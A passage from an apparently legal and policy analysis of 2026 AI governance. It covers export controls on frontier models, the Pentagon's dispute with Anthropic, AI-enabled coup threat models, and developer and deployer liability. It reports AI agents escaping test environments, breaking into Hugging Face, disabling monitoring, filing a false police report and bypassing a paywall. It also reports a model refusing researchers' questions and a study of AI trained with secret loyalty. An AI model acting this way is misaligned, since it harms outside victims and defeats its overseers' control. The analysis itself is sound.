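In return for the lifting of the controls, Anthropic agreed to look for security problems proactively, according to DW, and to let the government test frontier models before release, according to Bove. It would also work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google to develop a common scale for the severity of "jailbreaks", which are ways around a model's safeguards.

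OpenAI had planned an open launch for GPT-5.6, but on 26 June, at the government's request, it released only a limited preview to partners whose names it had shared with officials. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had given the "green light" for a broad launch.

The government's influence may then have become more formal. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) cites a July CNBC report that Anthropic and OpenAI now needed government approval for the lists of partners that get their security models early. CNBC relied on two unnamed people, and the White House says participation is voluntary.

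Officials also kept secret the framework they finished in August for reviewing new models. Secrecy about the tests is reasonable, since a developer that knew the exact questions could train its model to pass them, and the answers might help attackers. It is harder to justify keeping the basic procedure secret. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, lists what a developer should be able to find out: which abilities trigger a review, how long the review can last, who gets early access, how to appeal and what the public will learn. She points out that export rules have long combined secret assessments with public thresholds. A company selling encryption software, for example, could tell from the length of its keys whether it needed a licence.

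De Mooy writes that, days after Trump signed the order, the administration also reportedly told the government's testing centre to stop publishing its assessments of models.

### Licensing without a statute

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning think tank Center for American Progress, argues that these steps together amount to licensing. The government decides what standard a model must meet, who can use it early and when the public gets it. OpenAI could legally have refused to limit GPT-5.6, but it had just seen the government take a competitor's best models off the market. Kessler made the threat fairly explicit when he told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they ignored the voluntary process.

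The comparison with licensing is useful but incomplete. A company that releases a product without a required licence breaks the law, while OpenAI would have broken none. But the informal system is harsher in one respect, because a licence holder can usually expect notice and reasons before officials revoke the licence. According to Reuters' source, Anthropic had the government's approval for Fable and lost its foreign market three days after the launch.

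The Cato Institute describes much the same events as pressure without rules. It complains that companies have more and more duties and commitments, but nothing specifies which agency judges them or when they have failed. Cato adds that the government can punish a company without giving it a way to appeal. This is slightly overstated, because the customer's lawsuit shows that someone can at least try to challenge a decision. But the export control statute exempts the department's decisions from ordinary judicial review, so a challenger has to show that officials exceeded their authority or violated the Constitution. That is difficult when no outsider has seen the officials' evidence.

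The two think tanks agree on the main facts and differ on the remedy. The Center for American Progress accepts that restricting Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. It wants Congress to create a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a way for Congress to overrule the president. Cato mainly wants to limit what officials may do and doesn't ask for a new power. A statute could satisfy most of both demands by allowing officials to restrict a frontier model only under its terms. If it left export controls available, a president could choose whichever law had fewer safeguards.

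### What the courts made of the Pentagon dispute

The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. The company agreed to drop most of its restrictions, but not those on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. On 24 February Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, gave it three days to agree and said he would otherwise label it a supply-chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with it.

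Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled on 27 August that these measures were unlawful. In her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), she found that officials had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and denied it a hearing. The government's whole rationale was a four-page memorandum written after two of the three measures. Its lawyers had conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other opaque AI model, which left only the claim that officials couldn't trust the company. She noted that Hegseth's threats contradicted each other because one treated Anthropic as essential to national security and the other as a danger to it.

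A federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., reached the opposite result on 25 September about a parallel designation under a different statute. The majority required only a reasonable concern about risk, not bad intent by the company, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). Claude had refused to answer some questions from researchers at one agency, and the Pentagon feared that a refusal during a military operation could lead to deaths. The judges also rejected Anthropic's free-speech claim, so the two rulings differ on more than the statutes' wording. In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026), and no decision had been reported by early December.

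The Pentagon has a reasonable interest in suppliers it can rely on. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, a pro-Trump think tank, argues that Judge Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a vendor keeps control over lawful military uses. But the Pentagon could have bought from someone else, as Lin pointed out, without telling its contractors to stop dealing with Anthropic on unrelated work. In MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, 17 former officials warn that the appeals ruling would let any administration punish a company that falls out of favour.

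The dispute was about government purchasing, so it is indirect evidence about inspection. But it shows that officials can give a security reason for a measure that a court later finds was retaliation. The table compares what is on the record in both episodes with what critics infer.

| Feared misuse | On the record | Inferred or disputed |
|---|---|---|
| Favouring friends | Officials chose who could use Mythos first during the controls and published no criteria | They chose partners for political reasons |
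| Punishing critics | One court found retaliation in the Pentagon dispute; another upheld a parallel measure | The June export controls were also retaliation |
| Directing what models say | Trump issued an executive order against "woke AI" | Officials demand political changes before they let a model out |
| Taking capabilities | Hegseth threatened to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions | Officials would keep an unreleased model for their own use |

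### Companies or officials who seize power

Leaving developers unmonitored also carries a political danger. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought, argues that AI could let a small group take over a country. Someone who attempts a coup today needs soldiers, police and civil servants to cooperate, and enough of them may refuse to make it fail. If AI systems could do their work, the plotters would need far fewer people.

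Forethought's paper describes three ways this could happen. A head of state could openly replace officials and soldiers with AI systems that obey only him. A company executive or a spy could secretly train a model to serve one person, and that loyalty could persist in later models it helps build. Or a few people could have exclusive access to systems that are much better than anyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons.

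Nobody has carried out such a coup, and the argument depends on AI becoming much more capable and widely used in government and the military. Secret loyalty is the route easiest to connect with existing evidence, because only the teams with deep access found the hidden objective in the experiment by Marks and colleagues. Outside inspectors with similar access could have a real chance of catching a loyalty that the public would miss.

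The same access would be dangerous if it all went to the president's office. An inspector who can examine an unreleased model can tell his superiors what it does, and they may want it. Davidson and colleagues therefore propose spreading oversight among several bodies. Several independent groups would test each model, and both the legislature and the executive would have their own technical experts. Developers would share information about their models' abilities and let several independent parties use those abilities. Governments would buy military AI from more than one supplier, and no single person could direct enough of it to stage a coup. Each extra body with access would also give hackers another place to steal a model from. Sharing test results widely but restricting access to the weights would reduce that risk.

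### Which safeguards would have helped

Published criteria would have made the biggest difference in June. If the rules had stated how serious a jailbreak must be to justify a restriction, Anthropic could have argued that this one was not that serious, and Congress could have checked whether officials treated other developers the same way. A criterion such as "unacceptable risk to national security" would be too vague to do this, because it would fit almost any capable model.

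Requiring a judge's approval would have forced officials to put their evidence in writing. Under ARI's proposed 72-hour limit on emergency orders, they would have had to go to court by 15 June. But judges tend to defer to the government on national security, as the appeals court in Washington did, especially when they hear only one side. The secret court that approves American intelligence surveillance rejected only about a dozen of nearly 34,000 applications between 1979 and 2012, although officials often changed an application after a judge objected. A developer's lawyers, with security clearances if necessary, should therefore be able to see the evidence and answer it.

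Review deadlines are popular but would have made little difference in these cases. De Mooy wants a maximum review period, after which the developer could release its model unless officials invoked a specific legal power. This would stop officials from blocking a product by never deciding. But the June controls lasted 18 days, and OpenAI apparently waited 12 days for its broad launch, so a 30-day limit would have changed neither.

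Reports to the legislature could reveal a pattern that no single company can see. De Mooy suggests annual figures on how many models officials reviewed, how long the reviews took and what officials decided, with a duty to alert an inspector general if the reports stop. The reports work only if legislators want to use them. At the July hearing, the members who questioned Kessler about the controls were Democrats, then the minority in the House. When asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said another part of the department assesses models.

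Separating the inspectors from other parts of government matters most for the danger that officials will take capabilities for themselves. Under the June order, the director of the NSA decides which models qualify for review. Because the NSA breaks into foreign computers, it has its own reasons to want a model that finds unknown flaws, and perhaps to want some of those flaws left unrepaired. Oversight also overlaps with purchasing. Emil Michael, who negotiated the Pentagon's contract with Anthropic and wrote the memorandum that justified blacklisting the company, is now vice chair of the White House task force that deals with AI developers.

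Completely separating inspectors from intelligence agencies would be a mistake, because inspectors need secret information about weapons and foreign hackers. The agencies could advise the inspectors without getting access to the models. American tax law has a similar barrier. After President Nixon's aides sought audits of his opponents, Congress restricted the White House's access to tax returns, and since 1998 it has been a crime for a president to ask for an audit of a particular taxpayer. Congress could also forbid the White House to request an inspection of a particular developer.

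### Signs that the safeguards hold

Outsiders could measure whether the government treats companies equally. If the industry adopts the common jailbreak scale that Anthropic promised to develop, researchers could compare models with similar scores. Suppose officials restricted four of five such models from companies that had criticised the administration, and one of five from companies that hadn't. Ten cases would be too few to prove retaliation, but they would justify an inspector general's demand for the files. A change of president would provide another test, since a fair system should treat the same companies roughly the same afterwards.

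Researchers could also look at what happens when officials lose. If judges never reject a request to restrict a model, we can't tell from that alone whether the requests are all sound or the judges are too deferential. A case in which a judge rejected a request and officials obeyed without invoking another law would be more informative. After Judge Lin's ruling, Michael announced that Anthropic was still a supply-chain risk, as the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* reports. He had a legal basis for saying so, because her ruling didn't cover the parallel designation. That gap also meant that a company could win its case on every main point and remain blacklisted.

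## Who answers for harm, the developer or the deployer

People harmed by an AI model may not know whom to sue, because several companies can stand between the developer and the person who relied on the model's answer. The victim may get nothing if each company can blame the next, but making every company liable for everything may lead businesses to avoid tools they could have used safely.

### One wrong answer and four parties

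A hypothetical developer, Dogwood, sells access to its model. A small software company, Elm, uses the model to build a medicines assistant, and a pharmacy chain, Fir, puts the assistant on its website. Ana, who takes the blood thinner warfarin, asks the assistant whether she can take ibuprofen for a sore knee. It answers yes. The combination raises the risk of bleeding, and Ana ends up in hospital with losses of $400,000.

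Dogwood's tests had shown that the model got 2% of questions about drug combinations wrong, so the company told its customers to check such answers against a medical database. Elm left out the check because it slowed the assistant down. Fir had received three complaints about bad answers but kept the assistant running. Ana didn't read the leaflet in the packet.

| | What they could foresee | What they could have done | Whether they can pay |
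|---|---|---|---|
| Dogwood | Errors of this kind, but not this conversation | Trained the model to refer such questions to a pharmacist | Easily |
| Elm | That patients would ask this sort of question | Added the database check | Only $100,000 |
| Fir | More bad answers, after the complaints | Switched the assistant off | Yes, through its insurer |
| Ana | The danger, if she had read the leaflet | Asked a pharmacist | She bears any loss she can't recover |

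American juries often divide fault by percentage. Suppose a jury sets Ana's losses at $400,000 and assigns 10% of the fault to Dogwood, 50% to Elm, 30% to Fir and 10% to Ana herself. If each company owes only its own share, Ana collects $40,000 from Dogwood, $100,000 from Elm, which is all Elm has, and $120,000 from Fir, for a total of $260,000. Under joint and several liability, she can collect the companies' combined 90%, or $360,000, from whichever of them can pay. California generally applies this rule to financial losses such as medical bills, but not to pain and suffering.

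Contracts can then shift the cost between the companies. A developer's standard terms may cap what it owes a business customer, for instance at one year's fees. If Elm paid Dogwood $60,000 a year under such a contract, Elm could recover at most $60,000 from Dogwood, however bad the model was. The cap doesn't limit Ana's claim, because she never signed the contract.

The hardest question in holding a developer responsible is often whether it could have foreseen the harm. Bengio and colleagues warn that dangerous capabilities could go undetected before deployment, which helps a developer argue that it couldn't have known about a particular danger. But a developer that knows its tests miss some dangers has good reason to keep monitoring the model after release.

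Since January 2026, California's AB 316 has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that someone else was more at fault.

### What courts have decided so far

Air Canada had tried a similar argument in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). After his grandmother died in 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot told him he could buy a ticket and claim the discount within 90 days, but Air Canada's policy didn't allow claims after travel. The airline refused to refund him and suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions.

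A tribunal in British Columbia called this "a remarkable submission". It held Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation, a careless false statement on which someone reasonably relies. The chatbot's answer had linked to the correct policy, but the tribunal saw no reason for a customer to trust one part of the airline's website more than another. Air Canada had to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

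The tribunal hears small claims, and its decisions don't bind other courts. Moffatt sued only the airline, so the tribunal didn't decide whether a company that supplied the chatbot would owe anything. The tribunal's reasoning would still help Ana against Fir, which also chose to let software answer its customers.

In July 2024 an American judge, Rita Lin, allowed a discrimination claim against a supplier of hiring software. Derek Mobley had applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday, whose software screens applicants for employers, and claimed that the software discriminated against him. Workday replied that it wasn't the employer. Lin let him sue Workday as the employers' agent, because the employers had allegedly delegated the job of rejecting candidates to its software. She didn't decide whether the software discriminated.

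In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, filed in October 2024, Megan Garcia sued both the maker of the Character.AI chatbot app and Google, which she said had supplied technology for the app and helped to build it. She sued after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. Her claims included negligence and strict product liability.

In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway in Florida let most of the case proceed. She accepted that the app could be a product for claims about its design, such as a failure to check users' ages, but not for claims about the ideas in its conversations. She declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. She also let Garcia pursue Google as the maker of a component. If other courts follow that reasoning, a developer like Dogwood could be liable for a defect in an app that another company sells.

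Garcia, Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle in January 2026. A settlement sets no precedent, and Conway had assumed Garcia's allegations were true only to decide whether the case could go on. Other judges can adopt Conway's reasoning but don't have to.

In *Raine v. OpenAI*, the developer and the deployer are the same company. Adam Raine, 16, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in San Francisco on 26 August, according to the Washington Examiner's *CA, Delaware attorneys general concerned about OpenAI*. They allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT defectively, failed to warn of its dangers, and was negligent. According to their complaint, OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm but did not end the conversations. In November, OpenAI replied that Adam had misused ChatGPT and broken its terms, and that ChatGPT had directed him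 to help more than 100 times.

Both figures could be accurate, in which case a jury would have to decide whether directing Adam to sources of help was enough once the company's own systems had detected the danger. No verdict had been reported by early December 2026.

Later plaintiffs have used similar theories. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) combines product liability and negligence with "negligent undertaking", a claim that a company took on the job of protecting someone and did it carelessly. This theory could make a developer with weak safeguards easier to sue than one with none, though a developer with none would still face the product liability and negligence claims.

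States have also sued OpenAI. On 1 June 2026 Florida sued the company and Altman personally for negligence, strict liability, public nuisance and deceptive practices, seeking up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that by mid-November at least eight states were suing OpenAI over harm to ChatGPT users.

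### California's suit over the Hugging Face break-in

California's own suit is about people and organisations that may never have used ChatGPT. OpenAI built and ran the agents that broke into Hugging Face, so it has no deployer to blame. The legal question is whether unsafe testing inside a company breaks laws written for other purposes.

Attorney General Rob Bonta filed the suit in San Francisco on 16 November. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI deliberately left safeguards off its experimental models and tested them in an environment it should have known they could escape. It also alleges that the company ignored or missed signs of escape in the weeks before the break-in, although it had assured the public that it kept its tests under strict control.

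OpenAI also told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta's public statement called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents", which readers could take to mean 80 attacks. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) points out that the 80 incidents are cases OpenAI reported, not confirmed cyberattacks.

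#### Two legal theories

Bonta's first theory is based on the state's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. A practice can be "fraudulent" under this law if it is likely to deceive the public, even if the company didn't intend it to. Bonta argues that OpenAI's safety promises were misleading and that the company let its agents enter other organisations' systems without permission.

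He also argues that the testing is a public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with a right that a whole community shares. According to IBTimes UK, the state claims that unsafe testing could cause more harm to companies, public bodies and people online than benefit to society. Some press reports merge the nuisance and deception claims, but OpenAI could limit its exposure to the deception claim by promising less, while the nuisance claim would apply even if it had promised nothing.

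Courts have ruled differently on whether manufacturers are liable for public nuisance. In 2017 a California appeals court held that paint manufacturers had created a public nuisance by promoting lead paint for use in homes while knowing it was dangerous. In 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court overturned a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioids, partly because the company no longer controlled the drugs once it had sold them. That objection is weaker here because OpenAI was still running the agents. OpenAI's better argument is that the public no longer faces a hazard, because the damage so far has been limited and the company has since added safeguards.

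#### What California wants and how OpenAI replied

Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that California wants the court to order changes, including monitoring systems and secure testing environments. California also wants OpenAI to give up any profits it made through the alleged misconduct, and wants each of the two named defendants, OpenAI Group and the OpenAI Foundation, to pay $2,500 per violation.

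The size of the penalty depends on what the court counts as a violation. If it counted 80 losses of control against both defendants, the total would be 80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000. If it counted each time a consumer received a misleading promise, the total could be far larger. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over misleading marketing of surgical mesh, at $1,250 for each of about 240,000 violations.

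OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the suit appeared to "single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has found. He told the Associated Press that the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that act against its instructions. His point about other laboratories has some merit, since Anthropic's models also broke into outside systems, but it doesn't rebut the claim that OpenAI missed warnings.

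Bonta also uses OpenAI's own publications against it. The complaint cites nearly a decade of OpenAI's warnings about AI-powered cyberattacks as evidence that the company could have foreseen this one. It also mentions an October report in which OpenAI disclosed that agents inside the company had been able to disable monitoring. Other developers may respond by publishing less, but that would carry legal risk too, because Bonta also accuses OpenAI of withholding information.

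#### Why the case does not rest on SB 53 alone

The complaint's caption cites the Unfair Competition Law and a public nuisance statute rather than SB 53, perhaps for several reasons. State officials had already concluded that the break-in fell below SB 53's threshold for incident reports. SB 53 provides for fines, while Bonta is seeking court-ordered changes and OpenAI's profits. It also took effect only in January 2026, so it doesn't cover promises OpenAI made before then.

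SB 53 could still enter the case indirectly. The Unfair Competition Law covers "unlawful" practices, so the state can in principle use it to pursue breaches of other laws, possibly including SB 53. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their published safety frameworks, and Bonta accuses OpenAI of breaking its own internal policies. Fortune (2026) reported in February that the Midas Project had accused OpenAI of breaking its safety commitments when it launched another model, GPT-5.3-Codex.

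The suit is a good test of Dickinson's view that general laws can already deal with new technology. If the state wins, he will have a strong example. But he also worries about governments enforcing laws selectively, which is close to OpenAI's complaint.

### Other cases over the break-ins

Four days before California's lawsuit, the advocacy group Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. The complaint, Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), lists many incidents besides those involving Hugging Face. In one, an AI agent sent a false report to the Philadelphia police, and in another, an agent bypassed a paywall to reach Georgia's vote-count data.

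Unlike Bonta, the nonprofits are private plaintiffs, so they can use the Unfair Competition Law only if they have lost money or property because of the practice they are challenging. California's Supreme Court held in 2023 that an organisation can sometimes meet this test by showing that it diverted staff time to deal with the problem. The nonprofits would have to show such a loss for each company they are suing.

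Hugging Face has a more obvious loss, but as of early December there were no reports that it had sued. The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets hacking victims sue if they lose at least $5,000, but it generally requires intentional access without permission. OpenAI could argue that no employee intended the company's agents to access Hugging Face's systems. A negligence claim wouldn't require that intent, but American courts often refuse to award damages in such claims for purely financial losses.

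On 30 September 2026, Reuters reported that an FTC official had confirmed an industry-wide inquiry into Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. According to Axios, the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion, so the intrusion can't have prompted it. The FTC could use what it learns to bring a case over deceptive safety claims, but an inquiry is not a finding that anyone broke the law.

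The Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* says OpenAI "released" an experimental model in July, but OpenAI says it never meant to release the prototype. Product liability rarely covers unreleased models, so a plaintiff who relied on Pennsylvania's wording could choose the wrong claim.

### The EU's new product liability rules

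EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to write Directive 2024/2853, the new Product Liability Directive, into national law. The Directive makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of fault and treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It applies only to products that reach the market after that date. GPT-6 Astra came out in September, so claims about the original version would normally fall under the older rules.

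If Ana lived in the EU and the assistant was new enough, she could sue Elm as its manufacturer. She could also sue Dogwood if the model was a defective component that Elm had built in. Each would be liable for the full amount, and neither could use a contract to escape her claim. Fir would count as a manufacturer if it presented the assistant as its own product. Otherwise, she would normally have to prove Fir's fault under national law.

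The Directive also makes it easier to prove a case:

- If Ana presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, a court can order the companies to disclose relevant evidence, such as Dogwood's test results. The court must limit this to what is necessary and proportionate, and protect trade secrets.
- If a company refuses to disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective. It does the same if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.
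- If Ana proves a defect and her injury is typical of such a defect, the court presumes that the defect caused it.
- If the technology is so complex that she still faces excessive difficulty, she needs to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely. The court then presumes it.

A company can rebut each presumption. It can also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time, unless the country has removed that defence. Dogwood couldn't use this defence for errors that its own tests had found.

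A wrong answer may not count as a defect. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a newspaper column that mistakenly told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. A reader had a skin reaction, but the court held that the bad advice didn't make the newspaper a defective product. The new Directive's preamble likewise excludes information from its definition of a product. Dogwood and Elm could argue that the assistant only gave bad information. Ana could reply that the software's function is to produce answers, so a dangerous answer is a fault in the software. Her argument seems stronger, but no court has settled the point.

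The Directive also doesn't cover many of the harms in recent cases. Only natural persons can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to private property and loss of personal data. Hugging Face couldn't claim because it is a company. Moffatt couldn't have claimed either, because he lost only money. The Directive also excludes research prototypes that never reach the market.

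In 2022, the European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive. It would have made fault-based claims easier to bring, including some against deployers, through disclosure of evidence and a presumption of causation. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Claims against careless deployers in the EU therefore still depend mostly on national law, which varies between countries.

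### Deployers' duties under the AI Act

The AI Act gives deployers duties of their own when they use high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. They must follow the developer's instructions, give a competent person the authority to oversee the system, and monitor how it performs. They must also keep the system's logs for at least six months and report serious incidents. A deployer that substantially changes a system or puts its own name on it can also take on the developer's heavier duties.

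National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the EU had postponed the high-risk duties, the earliest of them to December 2027. Even once they apply, the Act won't give victims a right to damages. But a court could use the logs to see what the system did, and a deployer that ignored the developer's instructions would find it hard to claim it had taken reasonable care. Fir's medicines assistant might not count as high-risk, in which case most of these duties wouldn't apply to it.

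### Criminal liability

AI agents create a responsibility gap in criminal law, as Krook argues in *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026). An agent can't have criminal intent, a user may not have asked for the crime, and a developer may not have foreseen it. Krook adds that an agent can hire people online to do physical tasks, and those people may not know they are helping to commit a crime.

The English case of Jaswant Singh Chail shows how the law treats a user who does intend a crime. Chail told a chatbot on the Replika app that he planned to kill Queen Elizabeth II, and it encouraged him. He was caught in the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow in December 2021 and sentenced in 2023. Krook thinks a person who encouraged him in the same way would probably have been guilty as an accessory. The judge found that the chatbot's encouragement was part of the reason for the crime but did not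 focus on Replika's liability.

A user's deliberate crime can also protect a developer from a civil claim, because courts often treat it as an intervening act that breaks the chain of causation. This defence is weaker if the developer could have foreseen the crime. In *Doe v. OpenAI*, the plaintiff is suing for negligence and defective design, alleging that ChatGPT fed a user's delusions and helped him plan violence, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT*. Prosecutors had charged the user with four felonies involving bomb threats and assault with a deadly weapon. AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026) notes that British Columbia has sued OpenAI over a mass school shooting, alleging that the company failed to report the shooter's violent activity on ChatGPT.

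Prosecutors don't always have to prove that a company wanted the harm. In 2020 the California utility PG&E pleaded guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter after its badly maintained equipment started a wildfire. A developer whose managers ignored clear warnings might face a similar charge if its agents killed someone. Hacking charges are harder to prove because they generally require intentional access. To close part of this gap, Krook proposes strict liability offences for developers that cause public harm or systemic risks. These would make convictions easier, but they could punish a company that had taken every reasonable precaution.

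### Developer, deployer or both

Holding only the developer liable has practical advantages. Dogwood knows the model best, can pay damages, and can protect every pharmacy at once by fixing the model. But Elm would then save money by leaving out the database check, because Dogwood would pay for any resulting injuries. Dogwood might respond by banning all medical uses, including careful ones.

If deployers alone were liable, Fir would have good reason to act on complaints, but it couldn't retrain the model and might not be able to find out why it failed. Dogwood would have little financial reason to reduce its 2% error rate unless customers left. The rule also wouldn't cover a developer's internal tests unless it treated the developer as the deployer.

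Joint liability suits Ana best because she doesn't need to know which company made the mistake, and Elm's lack of money doesn't reduce her compensation. The drawback is that Dogwood, at 10% fault, might have to pay for the carelessness of hundreds of small companies. Some American states limit this by applying joint liability only to defendants above a certain share of the fault, normally 50% in Texas. Under the Texas rule, none of the three companies would owe more than its own share, and Ana would again receive $260,000. A threshold of 25% would make Fir cover Elm's missing $100,000 while protecting Dogwood.

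The California case could clarify how far existing law covers dangerous testing. If the judge rejected the nuisance theory because the known damage was small, the state would need a new law to stop such tests before anyone suffers serious harm. If only the deception claim survived, a developer that promised little would be safer from lawsuits than one that promised a lot and fell short. A trial judge's ruling wouldn't bind other courts, so developers would have to wait for an appeals court's decision to know how the law applies to them.

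A verdict in *Raine* would show how a jury weighs a chatbot's warnings against a user's misuse, and an appeal could settle whether California treats a chatbot as a product. European courts will take longer. The Court of Justice is unlikely to rule before 2028 on whether a chatbot's wrong answer is a defect, because someone must first suffer harm from a product released after 9 December and bring a claim, and a national court must then refer the question.
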